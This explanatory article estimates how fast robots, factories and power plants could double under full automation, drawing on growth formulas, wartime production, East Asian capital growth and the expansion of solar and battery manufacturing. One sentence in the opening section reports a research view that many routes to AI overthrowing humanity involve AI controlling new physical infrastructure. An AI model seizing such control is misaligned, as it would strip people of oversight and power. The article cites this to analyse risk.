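# How fast could robots, factories and power plants double after full automation?

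## What does it mean for physical capital to double?

Physical capital is the stock of durable things that people use to produce other things, such as factories, machines, robots, mines, power plants and data centres. It has grown slowly, roughly in step with economic output, which doubled about every 30 years in recent history, according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). According to several analyses published since 2025, the stock and its output might double about once a year under full automation, the condition in which machines can do every task in production that people now do. Researchers call this rapid growth, in which robots and factories make more robots and factories, an industrial explosion. The estimates assume full automation and do not forecast whether or when it will come.

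Today, more factories are of little use without workers to staff them. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out capital. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) If machines can be the workers, factories can produce their own workforce, output can be reinvested in more machines, and growth compounds. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes an array of factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The array can reproduce itself only as a whole, so no single robot has to copy itself.

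Economic theory supports the same conclusion. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) starts from the finding that labour and capital currently complement each other, so the scarcer of the two limits output. Because capital accumulates and labour does not, growth in rich countries depends on technology that makes each worker more productive, which has improved by about 2% a year. Machines that could substitute for workers would remove the labour constraint even if technology stopped improving.

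Researchers care about the doubling time for two reasons. First, AI depends on people as long as mines, power plants and chip factories need human workers, and a short doubling time would shorten that period. Forethought adds that many of the ways AI might overthrow humanity involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Second, the doubling time affects rivalry between countries. Binder notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, whereas with a doubling time of 30 years it means about 5% more. Forethought points out that this ratio stays fixed if both countries then grow at the same steady rate, and increases if growth keeps accelerating, unless the country that is behind catches up by copying the leader's technology.

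### Stock, production, capacity and GDP

In this debate, a claim about doubling can refer to any of four quantities: the stock of capital, the yearly production of a particular good, the capacity of the plants that make it, or gross domestic product (GDP). These can double at different rates, so a claim that something will double every year means little until one knows which quantity is meant.

The capital stock is all the physical capital in place at a given moment. Statistical offices estimate it from records of past investment. Under the method the OECD describes, they add up what firms bought over the years, give older assets less weight, and drop those that have reached the end of their service life. A ten-year-old lorry counts for less than a new one, and a 30-year-old lorry counts for nothing. For its own productivity figures, the OECD assumes an average life of 15 years for most machinery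 and 40 years for non-residential buildings. This method gives the productive stock, which measures what the assets can contribute to production. National balance sheets instead use the wealth stock, which values the same assets at market prices.

Confusing those two measures can make capital appear to grow faster than it does. FRED's *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's database, gives the value of US private fixed assets as $51.9 trillion in 2020 and $66.3 trillion in 2022, a 28% increase. At that rate the stock would double in under six years. But the series is in current dollars and inflation was high in those years, so part of the increase came from higher prices for existing buildings and equipment.

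Official fixed assets are also broader than physical capital in the sense used here. They totaled $70.3 trillion in 2024 and include houses, software and the creation of a song, as the US Bureau of Economic Analysis explains in *Fixed Assets by Type*. Arora (2026), the bureau's director, recommends the accounts to anyone who wants to know how far a shortage of factories or equipment limits production, but that requires picking out the relevant assets. Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), does this and finds about $27 trillion of private equipment and structures, or $34 trillion with the highways, water systems and public electric utilities that industry relies on.

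Yearly production is a flow, measured in units per year, and it can grow at a different rate from the stock for a long time. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019) put the number of industrial robots in use in 2018 at 2,439,543 and the number installed that year at 422,271. For 2025, the federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reported 5 million in use and a little over 600,000 installed. The stock therefore doubled in about seven years, while annual installations rose by only 42%. At that pace, installations would take about 14 years to double. A stock grows whenever additions exceed retirements, even if additions hardly rise. The stock of robots grew by roughly 400,000 in 2025, which implies that factories retired close to 200,000.

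When growth speeds up, production doubles before the capital stock does. The two settle at the same growth rate only after a long period of steady growth. Rapid growth in one factory product's output is therefore weak evidence of how fast the whole capital stock is growing. It is weaker still because one industry can expand by drawing steel, electricity and workers from others, which all industries together cannot do.

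The Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* defines capacity as the greatest output a plant can maintain on a realistic work schedule, allowing for normal downtime and assuming that enough inputs are available. US industry used 79.5% of its capacity on average between 1972 and 2024, so in a typical year it could have produced about a quarter more without new factories. Manufacturing has gone above 90% only in wartime. Plants could exceed this measure of capacity if robots worked the hours that human schedules leave idle. Higher utilisation of existing plants could therefore raise output sharply without any growth in capital, but only once. An industry could also double its capacity without raising production, if the new lines stood idle.

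BEA's *Gross Domestic Product* defines GDP as the total value of goods and services produced minus the value of the inputs used to produce them. GDP uses prices to add up different goods and services, and an industrial explosion would change prices enormously. If factories make twice as many machines and the price of each one halves, spending on machines stays the same. Statisticians correct for price changes, but they still need weights to combine machines with haircuts, and those weights also come from prices.

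For this reason, Binder declines to convert his results into GDP. He measures physical output instead, arguing that military power, employment and material abundance depend on how much gets built. That seems reasonable for his question. But a doubling in his sense is not a doubling of living standards, because the fastest-growing economy in his calculation produces machinery, materials and energy, with little for consumers. His figures are also not directly comparable with those of economists, who usually define "explosive growth" by world output, often as growth of 30% a year or more.

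### From growth rates to doubling times

If a quantity grows at a continuous rate g per year, so that growth compounds at every instant, then

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g years.

Statistics more often report r, the percentage change from one year to the next. In that case

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + r).

The distinction between continuous and year-over-year growth rates matters mainly at high rates. Growth of 2.3% gives a doubling time of about 30 years by either formula. But a continuous rate of 1.0 per year means an increase of 172% over a year and a doubling time of 8.3 months, while growth of 100% from one year to the next means a doubling time of exactly a year and a continuous rate of 0.69. The robot stock's 9% growth in 2025 corresponds to a doubling time of eight years, and the economists' 30% to 2.6 years.

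A different route to a doubling time starts from the payback time, the time a piece of capital needs to produce output equal to its own cost. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and produces $100,000 of new machinery a year, so that its payback time P is one year. If the owner saves up the whole sum before buying a second machine, one machine becomes two after a year, and the doubling time equals P. If the owner reinvests every month, the additions start producing early, and the doubling takes 8.7 months. With continuous reinvestment the growth rate is 1/P, so

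doubling time = ln 2 × P ≈ 0.69 P,

or 8.3 months here. This assumes that new capital starts work the moment someone pays for it. Nobody can run a twelfth of a steel mill, and delays between spending and production push the doubling time back up.

Forethought calculates that a humanoid robot might earn back its cost in about five months. It uses this payback time as a first estimate of the doubling time, then corrects it upwards. With continuous reinvestment, a five-month payback time would give a doubling time of three and a half months.

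The bigger problem with payback figures is that they leave out the other things a machine needs to work. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour, and so pays for itself in six weeks. Multiplying by 0.69 gives a doubling time of about a month for robots, but his estimate for the whole economy is about a year. The robot earns its $30 an hour only because it has a factory to work in, with machine tools, materials and a power supply. Twice as many robots would need twice as much of all that, so growth depends on the payback time of the entire capital stock.

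### Reinvestment and wear

Real economies consume part of their output, and their machines wear out. Trammell and Korinek write the yearly change in the capital stock K as sAK − δK (their symbol for depreciation is d). Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

g = sA − δ.

Here s is the reinvestment share, the fraction of output that goes into new capital. A is the output that a unit of capital produces in a year, or in Trammell and Korinek's words, "how many machines a machine can build per year". δ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out or goes out of use each year. If all output is reinvested and no capital is lost (s = 1 and δ = 0), the growth rate is A, which makes A the inverse of the payback time.

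Forethought estimates A roughly by dividing the $2.6 trillion that US manufacturing produced in 2022 by the $5.4 trillion of physical capital it used, which gives 0.48. If we round this to 0.5 and suppose that 5% of capital wears out each year, an economy that reinvests all its output has g = 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, and its capital doubles in about 1.5 years. If it reinvests a fifth, g = 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, and doubling takes about 14 years. Cutting reinvestment by a factor of five makes the doubling time about nine times as long because replacing worn-out capital takes a tenth of output in both cases.

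How much depreciation matters depends on the reinvestment share. The table gives doubling times for A = 0.5.

| Reinvestment share | 5% depreciation | 10% depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 4.6 years |
| 20% | 14 years | never |

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, equipment typically depreciates 10–20% a year and structures 2–4%, so a 5% rate implies a stock made up mostly of structures. If about a fifth of output is reinvested, as it is today, full automation with these numbers would double capital in 14 years at best. With a more machine-heavy stock, capital might not grow. The short doubling times require both machines that can do the work and a large shift from consumption to investment.

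The share reinvested does not mean the same thing in every source. *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes two countries of equal size that could both grow at a continuous rate of 0.80 a year. One saves everything and the other saves half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the second. That arithmetic works if saving half halves the growth rate, to 0.40, which is true when the share applies to output left after replacing worn-out capital. In the formula above, s applies to all output, so lowering it from 1 to 0.5 cuts growth by more than half.

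The formula also treats A as a constant. Economists call this the AK model, and Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* identifies its key assumption as the absence of diminishing returns to capital. That assumption is plainly false when the workforce is fixed. If capital earns a third of income, as is standard in textbooks, doubling the machines but not the workers raises output by only 26%, so A drops from 0.5 to about 0.31. In an economy that reinvests a fifth of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year, growth would fall from 5% to 1.3% a year by the time capital had doubled. Without better technology, growth would stop once the capital stock reached about 2.8 times its starting size.

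Full automation changes this because the number of workers can double along with the machines. A could still fall for other reasons, such as poorer ores or tasks that turn out to need people. A is also one number covering steel mills, power plants and chip factories, and more detailed estimates replace it with tables of what each industry buys from every other.

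## How fast have economies and industries grown at their fastest?

China and South Korea have had some of the fastest capital growth on record, and in their best decades each took about six years to double its capital stock. Production of some individual goods has doubled in less than a year. During the Second World War, the United States doubled its yearly production of fighter planes about every eight months and its production of tanks in under six months. But the tank industry could draw on the rest of the economy, so its growth is a poor guide to how fast a whole economy can grow.

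### Whole economies

China's inflation-adjusted capital stock rose from $19.0 trillion in 2002 to $63.7 trillion in 2012, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for China*, which uses data from the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts. That is 12.9% a year, or a doubling every 5.7 years. In FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*, the fastest decade is 1986–96, when the stock grew 12.2% a year, doubling every 6.0 years. Both countries grew faster over shorter periods. Between 1976 and 1979, Korea's stock grew fast enough to double in 4.8 years. China's fastest year was 1959, during the Great Leap Forward, when its stock grew 16%, but by 1962 it was shrinking.

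OECD estimates of productive capital are similar. Since 1985, this capital grew fastest in 2010 in China (13.2%) and in 1991 in South Korea (14.0%), according to CEIC's *China GDP* and *South Korea GDP*. Growth has since slowed in both countries, and at the 2025 rates China's stock would double in 11 years and Korea's in 28. The Penn World Table also counts housing, so its records may not match the growth of factories and machines alone.

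Statistics on Soviet capital in the 1930s are too poor to use, so economic historians rely on industrial output. Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman (1962), in *Aggregative Growth Trends*, estimate that industrial output grew 12.1% a year between 1928 and 1937, which gives a doubling time of 6.1 years. Growth varied widely between industries. Output of transport equipment doubled every two years, civilian machinery every 2.6 years, and fuel and electricity together every 4.2 years. Consumer goods took 13 years, and textiles 21. The boom was short. Excluding output from territory the Soviet Union annexed, Nutter and colleagues' growth rates imply that industry produced about as much in 1940 as in 1937.

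The United States grew faster still during the war, starting from a depressed economy. Early in 1943, Time magazine reported that industrial production was 89% above its level before war broke out in 1939, which implies a doubling time of about 3.7 years. But production had risen only 16% in the latest year, and experts hoped for perhaps another 10% by midsummer before it reached its ceiling. The whole economy grew more slowly than industry. The historian Tassava puts gross national product (GNP), a measure similar to GDP, at $88.6 billion in 1939 and $135 billion in 1944, in constant dollars, which implies a doubling time of 8.2 years.

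World output grows more slowly than any of these. It doubled between 2000 and 2019 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*), which is faster than the 30-year doubling time Forethought uses. Roodman describes a conventional forecast in which growth settles at 2.5% a year or less as populations stop growing and poorer countries catch up. At 2.5%, output takes 28 years to double.

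| Economy and period | Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1939 to January 1943 | Industrial output | about 20% | 3.7 years |
| Soviet Union, 1928–37 | Fuel and electricity | 18.0% | 4.2 years |
| China, 2002–12 | Capital stock | 12.9% | 5.7 years |
| South Korea, 1986–96 | Capital stock | 12.2% | 6.0 years |
| Soviet Union, 1928–37 | Industrial output | 12.1% | 6.1 years |
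| United States, 1939–44 | GNP | 8.8% | 8.2 years |
| World, 2000–19 | Output | 3.7% | 19 years |

Over much longer periods, the world's growth rate has changed. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides two million years of estimated world output into eras of steady growth. In Hanson's preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 909 years in the farming era. The industrial era has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world reaches that rate only gradually, as industry displaces the older economy. If the growth rate jumped again by a similar factor, output would double about every one to two weeks.

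This is weak evidence for any particular doubling time. Hanson extrapolates from three earlier jumps, one of which is the change from the evolution of animal brains to human hunting. His equation also implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century, but it took 19. Roodman instead fits a smoothly accelerating curve to similar data. The curve reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, which he says conflicts with the laws of physics. A contributor to the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* concedes that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics may add little to verbal argument. The long record does show that a century of steady growth doesn't guarantee another, but neither curve contains information about how quickly people or robots can build a steel mill.

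### Single goods under a demand shock

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, compares yearly production multipliers before and after sudden shocks that forced manufacturers to make much more of a complex product. A multiplier of 2.8 means that factories made 2.8 times as many units as in the previous year. The last three columns below are calculated from these multipliers.

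| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 37 months | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 9 months | 5.6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 30 months | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | no growth | 5.4 months |
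| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 months |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 80 months | 30 months |

(FPV, or first-person-view, drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera.)

Denain and Rivière conclude that demand shocks have accelerated production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". That range excludes rubber and drones. Excluding rubber is reasonable because the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with massive government funding. Excluding drones is harder to justify, since they are the slowest case, one of the most recent, and one of the five types of robot whose production the report tries to forecast. The drone figure is for the whole world, and production in the war itself may have risen faster, since the report also describes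 it climbing from artisan workshops to more than 2 million drones a year. With all six cases, the range is 1.2 to 4.7, which is too wide to be much use for forecasting.

The acceleration factor is also easy to misread because it compares annual output multipliers, not growth rates. When US fighter production went from growing 25% a year to 180% a year, its growth rate rose sevenfold, but its multiplier rose only 2.2-fold, from 1.25 to 2.8. If output was flat beforehand, a factor of 1.4 gives a doubling time of about two years, and a factor of 2.2 gives ten and a half months. An industry that was already growing would double sooner with the same factor.

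### Why one good can outgrow the economy

Hanson observes that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the size of the whole starts to limit them. For example, American war production rose from 2% of GNP to 40% in 1943, according to Tassava. The economy was about one and a half times its pre-war size by then, so war production had grown roughly 30-fold. A factor of 20 came from its larger share of the economy, and a factor of 1.5 from the economy's growth. Without further economic growth, war production could have risen at most another 2.5-fold, even if the economy had produced nothing else.

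The same arithmetic applies to any industry. If the economy isn't otherwise growing, a product that accounts for 2% of output can double between five and six times before it makes up all output, and one that accounts for 0.01% can double 13 times. So small industries, such as solar panels and batteries in their early years, can keep doubling quickly for a long time without the whole economy growing any faster.

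In wartime America, much of the extra share came from consumers. American Heritage reports that the car industry made 100 cars in 1943, all for the government. Carmakers could switch their plants, machine tools and trained workers to military work, but the switch took time. They converted fully only in 1942, and Tassava dates their first substantial contribution to aircraft production to 1943. That year, aircraft output was 28 times its 1939 level and munitions output was 38 times, while steel output had only doubled.

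Producers of basic materials had no comparable resources to draw on. *The Decline in the Rate of Growth of Industrial Materials Output* (Moore, 1944) tracked 47 materials, including steel, petroleum, lumber and cement. Production rose 15% in 1940 and 17% in 1941, then not at all in 1942. It had levelled off by June 1941, six months before the United States entered the war, and stayed flat for more than two years while weapons production grew rapidly. Moore attributes the early rise at least partly to idle plants, which owners could restart without building anything. Once those plants were in use, munitions makers had to compete for a nearly fixed supply of materials. In late 1942 the government began allocating steel, aluminium and copper among industrial users. Donald Nelson, head of the War Production Board, also persuaded the military to reduce its demands, arguing that all-out production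 would damage the country's ability to keep producing after 1943.

Spending can shift in a similar way from consumption to investment. In FRED's *Real Gross Fixed Capital Formation for Republic of Korea*, inflation-adjusted yearly spending on new buildings and equipment rose eightfold between 1960 and 1970, doubling every 3.3 years. The capital stock lags behind when investment speeds up, and by 1970 it had risen only to 1.5 times its 1960 level, a pace that would double it in 16 years.

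An industrial explosion would need steel, power, machine tools and robots to grow together. The wartime multipliers are therefore the wrong measure of how fast it could happen, but they are useful for judging how quickly robot production could grow while robots are still a small part of the economy.

### How far the record applies to an automated economy

No whole economy has ever come close to doubling yearly, which is a fair objection to expecting it. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* considers the objection that even 30% growth is "very far out of the observed range", and replies that 120 years of steady growth cannot rule out an acceleration. A stronger reply is that every economy in the record had a limited workforce, and full automation removes that limit.

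The limit shows up in several of the cases. Soviet industry produced 2.8 times as much in 1937 as in 1928, but total hours worked also doubled. The extra hours account for about two-thirds of the growth, and Nutter and colleagues suspect that their figures understate the rise in employment. This source of growth can't be repeated, because a country can move its peasants into factories only once. In the United States, unemployment fell from 14.6% in 1940 to 1.2% in 1944. Time's *Sedan to Casablanca* reported that the average working week had risen from 38 hours to 42, and to as much as 55 in critical war industries. Moore found that by 1943 employment had fallen considerably in 11 of 14 basic industries, and he thought materials output was very unlikely to rise much unless that changed.

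South Korea's capital stock grew 3.2-fold between 1986 and 1996, faster than its workforce. Output grew only 2.4-fold, according to FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*, so each unit of capital produced about a quarter less in 1996 than in 1986. Some of that decline could reflect new housing, which adds little to industrial output, but diminishing returns to capital would also cause a decline.

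Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make the general version of this argument. In the growth models they favour, long-run growth cannot go far above the fastest rate of population growth, about 3% a year, until machines can substitute for labour, and then it becomes explosive. If they are right, slow growth in the past does not count against their theory, because the theory predicts it, but it does not confirm the theory either. They acknowledge that they are extrapolating their models beyond the conditions in which the models have been observed to work. Other bottlenecks could appear soon after the shortage of labour disappears.

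Past economies also consumed much of what they made. Holz (2015), in *China's Investment Rate*, reports that capital formation had reached 46% of China's spending by 2014, which is extraordinarily high but still less than half. As a rough calculation, suppose China had invested 46% of its output throughout its fastest decade and lost 5% of its capital to wear each year. By the formula g = sA − δ, each unit of capital would have produced about 0.37 units of output a year. If China had invested everything and the extra machines had been as productive as the rest, its capital would have doubled in a little over two years. That is much closer to the recent estimates than 5.7 years is, but still about twice as long as a year.

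Past growth is in some ways too favourable a guide to growth after full automation. Roodman notes that unusually fast national growth looks like catch-up, as it proved to be in Japan. A country that is catching up can buy machines and copy designs that others have already developed, but the world as a whole cannot. The United States in 1939 had idle factories as well as idle workers, and restarting a factory is much quicker than building one.

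Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, finds that total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) in manufacturing fell 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, he attributes this mainly to sudden, radical changes in what factories made. Manufacturers learned to build weapons more efficiently, but most of what they learned applied only to those products. An economy that switched abruptly from consumer goods to robots and machine tools might suffer a similar loss at first, which would lengthen its first doubling. AI might manage the switch better than wartime managers did, but we can't tell from the wartime record.

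The war comes closest to showing how fast an industry can grow when it can get nearly all the labour and money it wants. Makers of planes and tanks were roughly in that position, and their output doubled in under a year, which makes it hard to argue that complex machines inherently take years to produce in quantity. Steelmakers, however, expanded their capacity by only 8% between 1939 and 1942, a pace at which doubling would take 27 years. A general shortage of workers cannot explain most of this slow growth, because unemployment was still 9.9% in 1941. But steelmakers began with idle furnaces, and the government put most new construction into munitions plants, so nobody was trying to double steel capacity as fast as possible.

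## What does the growth of solar and battery manufacturing show?

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are the best modern benchmark for scaling up complex hardware. At their fastest, solar manufacturers doubled their yearly output in a year and a half. Between 2020 and 2025, the yearly volume of batteries put into use doubled about every two years. Both industries did this with human workers and without a war. Solar has since slowed sharply, mainly because factory capacity grew beyond demand. Both industries also drew on a much larger economy, so their growth is better evidence of how fast robots could multiply than of how fast all physical capital could.

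### Solar output

Solar manufacturing has four main steps. Chemical plants purify silicon into polysilicon, and other factories grow it into crystals and slice them into wafers. Cell makers turn the wafers into cells, which generate electricity, and assembly plants join the cells under glass into modules, the finished panels. Manufacturers measure the output of each step in gigawatts (GW), based on the peak power of the panels it will yield.

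Assembly plants produced 116 GW of solar modules in 2018 and 726 GW in 2024, according to IEA PVPS's *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the solar programme of the International Energy Agency (IEA). *Trends of PV industry* (Kaizuka and Okazaki, 2026) estimates 810 GW for 2025. For earlier years, the IEA's *Special Report on Solar PV Global Supply Chains* (2022) reports that emissions from solar manufacturing almost quadrupled between 2011 and 2021 while emissions per unit of output halved. Roughly, this implies that output rose almost eightfold.

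| Period | Yearly module output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–21 | up almost eightfold | a little over 3 years |
| 2018–21 | 116 to 241 GW | 2.8 years |
| 2021–23 | 241 to 612 GW | 1.5 years |
| 2023–25 | 612 to 810 GW | 4.9 years |

The slowdown looks worse by some measures than by others. The next table gives five for the same industry in the same year. The figures for capacity, shipments and total installations come from ITRPV (2026), an industry roadmap.

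| Measure in 2025 | Amount | Growth on 2024 | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module capacity | 1,460 GW a year | none | never |
| Module output | 810 GW | 12% | 6.3 years |
| Module shipments | 706 GW | 0.4% | over 160 years |
| Installations during the year | 698 GW | 16% | 4.7 years |
| All installations to date | 2,844 GW | 31% | 2.6 years |

Part of the 100 GW gap between output and shipments may be unsold stock, but the two numbers come from different surveys. Estimates of total installations also differ. Jäger-Waldau (2026) puts the total at 2,953 GW.

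A slowdown in annual shipments takes years to show up in cumulative totals. By ITRPV's count, manufacturers had shipped 3.1 GW of solar modules by the end of 2003 and 3,178 GW by the end of 2025. That is ten doublings in 22 years, or one every 2.2 years. The latest doubling took about as long as the average, even though shipments had stopped growing. If shipments stay at 706 GW a year, the next doubling will take four and a half years.

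Growth in yearly installations also slowed, from 93% in 2023 to about 30% in 2024 and 16% in 2025, according to IEA PVPS. SolarPower Europe, a trade association, expects installations to fall 8% in 2026, according to PV Tech. China accounts for about 60% of yearly installations, according to IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026).

### Capacity and the slowest step

Nameplate capacity, the output a factory is designed for, grew faster than output between 2021 and 2024.

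| Step | Capacity, end of 2021 (GW a year) | Capacity, end of 2024 (GW a year) | Doubling time | Output in 2024 (GW) | Output as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | 250 | 1,625 | 1.1 years | 950 | 58% |
| Wafers | 360 | 1,395 | 1.5 years | 804 | 58% |
| Cells | 410 | 1,427 | 1.7 years | 753 | 53% |
| Modules | 460 | 1,405 | 1.9 years | 726 | 52% |

Polysilicon, historically the slowest step to expand, has the shortest doubling time in the table because it had been the bottleneck. Demand exceeded supply as early as 2005, and the spot price eventually reached almost $400 a kilogram. Investment in new plants rose rapidly from 2008 and peaked in 2011, when the shortage had become 50% overcapacity. By the end of 2021, polysilicon was scarce again and its price had quadrupled, while wafer, cell and module factories had at least twice the capacity needed to meet demand.

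The IEA's cost figures help explain the difference. A polysilicon plant is a large chemical works that needs $200–400 million of infrastructure, and banks rarely finance a new one smaller than about 3 GW a year. A company can open a cell or module factory a thirtieth of that size for a few million dollars. New polysilicon plants also take time to reach full output.

Once the price made expansion worthwhile, though, polysilicon makers increased their capacity from 750,000 tonnes a year at the end of 2021 to 3.25 million at the end of 2024, doubling it every 1.4 years. Measured in gigawatts, capacity grew even faster, because cell makers cut the silicon they used from about three grams per watt to two. This is the strongest support in the solar record for expecting an industrial explosion, since a polysilicon plant has more in common with a steel mill than with a phone factory. It shows that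 capacity in heavy process industries can double in well under two years when investors want the plants and other industries can supply the steel, equipment and power.

### Overcapacity and cutbacks

Polysilicon makers built too much capacity, and the price fell from about $35 a kilogram in mid-2022 to $4.42 at the end of 2024. Two of China's largest producers, Tongwei and Daqo, announced production cuts that December. Module prices had already fallen below the cost of production, and five of the largest manufacturers expected to lose a combined $4.6–5.2 billion in 2025, according to company forecasts compiled by Kaizuka and Okazaki. Nine major polysilicon makers set up a joint venture to take surplus stock off the market, but China's market regulator warned in January 2026 that it might violate antitrust law. Major polysilicon makers cut production further in February. The Chinese government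 plans to eliminate excess capacity, and in April 2026 it stopped refunding value-added tax on exported panels.

Solar factories often stood partly idle even before the glut. Wafer makers used 85% of their capacity in 2016 but only 50% in 2021, and cell makers never got above 70% in that decade. US industry averages about 80%. Some of the idle solar capacity is obsolete, and nameplate totals can include old production lines that nobody wants to run. In 2024 alone, a newer cell design called TOPCon went from about 30% of the market to 70%, while the older design it displaced fell from 64% to about 20%. Such obsolescence raises depreciation well above the rate from physical wear alone, and it would do the same in an economy whose machines improved quickly.

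The slowdown after 2023 is therefore poor evidence of a physical limit on manufacturing. Assembly plants could have raised output from 810 GW to about 1,400 GW in 2025 without new construction. Demand for panels was weak partly because they are hard to install and connect. In a growing number of markets, the constraints are now permits, grid connections and congested power lines, according to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026). Panel factories grew faster than the systems needed to put panels to use, and an automated economy could run into the same problem.

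### Batteries

Battery manufacturing has not slowed as much. By the end of 2025, the world's factories had a nameplate capacity of more than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh) of lithium-ion cells a year, about 30% more than a year earlier, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026). At that rate, capacity doubles every 2.6 years. Annual deployment of lithium-ion batteries rose more than sixfold between 2020 and 2025, a doubling time of at most 1.9 years. Deployment in electric vehicles alone rose more than sevenfold, doubling in under 1.8 years, but grew by just under 30% in 2025.

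Battery manufacturing capacity is also far above use. Electric vehicles used 1.2 TWh of batteries in 2025, a little over 70% of the total, so total use was about 1.7 TWh, roughly two-fifths of the factories' nominal capacity. Some of the gap is ordinary overcapacity. Many producers of cathode material, the most expensive component of a cell, have lost money since 2023, and some are still expanding. The losses are uneven, since CATL, the largest battery maker, had an operating margin of 18% in 2025.

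The rest of the gap exists because new factories are slow to reach full output. The IEA reports that most battery factories can take more than five years from opening to get close to their nominal output, because new lines produce a lot of scrap and engineers need time to find the faults. Companies based in North America own over 35% of US battery capacity, but they made only about 3% of the batteries in electric vehicles sold in 2025.

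Slow ramp-up matters more the faster an industry grows. If capacity grows 30% a year and no plants close, nearly three-quarters of it is less than five years old. If capacity doubles every year, that share rises to 97%, so an economy that still needed five years to get factories working properly would have almost no mature ones. Established manufacturers ramp up faster than newcomers, and AI might greatly shorten the process, since much of the delay comes from a shortage of specialists who can diagnose problems. But estimates that treat a new factory as fully productive on its first day ignore this delay.

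### How the factories multiplied

Chinese companies built most of this capacity, and their solar plants are large and similar in design. New polysilicon plants in China can make 40,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, almost triple the historical average. New wafer plants there can make 5 to 20 GW a year, about five times as much as those elsewhere. For either step, a gigawatt of capacity costs about $60 million in China and three to four times as much in the United States, Europe or India. The IEA attributes the difference to China's shorter development and construction times, cheaper labour, materials and finance, economies of scale, and accumulated know-how.

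An industry can double in less time than it takes to build one plant, because companies build many plants at once. Tesla can build one of its giant factories in about two years, according to Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* An industry whose factories took that long could still double every year if it had enough of them under construction. It would have to pay for them well before they produced anything, and solar companies could raise that money from banks, investors and governments. If the whole economy were growing at that rate, it would have to find the resources within its own output.

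Chinese governments helped the solar industry throughout its growth. They treated it as strategic, supported demand with generous guaranteed prices for solar power, and gave factories cheap electricity. Total investment in Chinese solar factories between 2011 and 2021 exceeded $50 billion, ten times the European figure. Government support also contributed to the repeated gluts.

Makers of solar production equipment had to grow too. In 2008, ten companies in Germany, the United States, Switzerland and Japan sold almost 90% of the world's solar manufacturing equipment. By 2020 almost 1,900 firms made such equipment, more than 700 of them Chinese, and in 2021 all of the top ten were in China. Similar machines from Europe or America cost three to four times as much as Chinese ones. Equipment sales rose 80% between 2017 and 2021, to over $8 billion, a rate that would double them in 4.7 years.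 Module output grew considerably faster, so each dollar of equipment supported more production.

Lower costs, in turn, brought in more buyers. ITRPV finds that module prices have fallen 26% with each doubling of cumulative shipments since 1976. Some of the saving came from reducing the polysilicon in cells from 5.6 grams per watt in 2015 to about 2 grams in 2024. A tonne of polysilicon now makes nearly three times as many watts of cells, and that part of solar's growth required no new polysilicon plants.

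### Are these good precedents?

Forethought says that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high, and gives this as one reason to expect robots to multiply quickly at first. It does not say whether yearly production or the number in use doubled.

Solar module output doubled every 2.1 years between 2018 and 2023, but not in the decade before or the two years since. Battery deployment in vehicles doubled in under two years on average from 2020 to 2025. According to the IEA, though, carmakers produced only about 25% more electric cars in 2025 than in 2024, which implies a doubling time of about three years. The agency forecasts 15% growth in sales for 2026, according to ChinaEVHome's *IEA Forecasts Global EV Sales to Rise 15% to 23 Million* (2026), but Down To Earth reports that first-quarter sales were 8% lower than a year earlier. Smartphone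 sales levelled off in the mid-2010s, once most people who could afford a phone had one. A two-year doubling time therefore describes a boom lasting perhaps five years. That might be enough for robots, since production would grow almost sixfold in five years at that rate.

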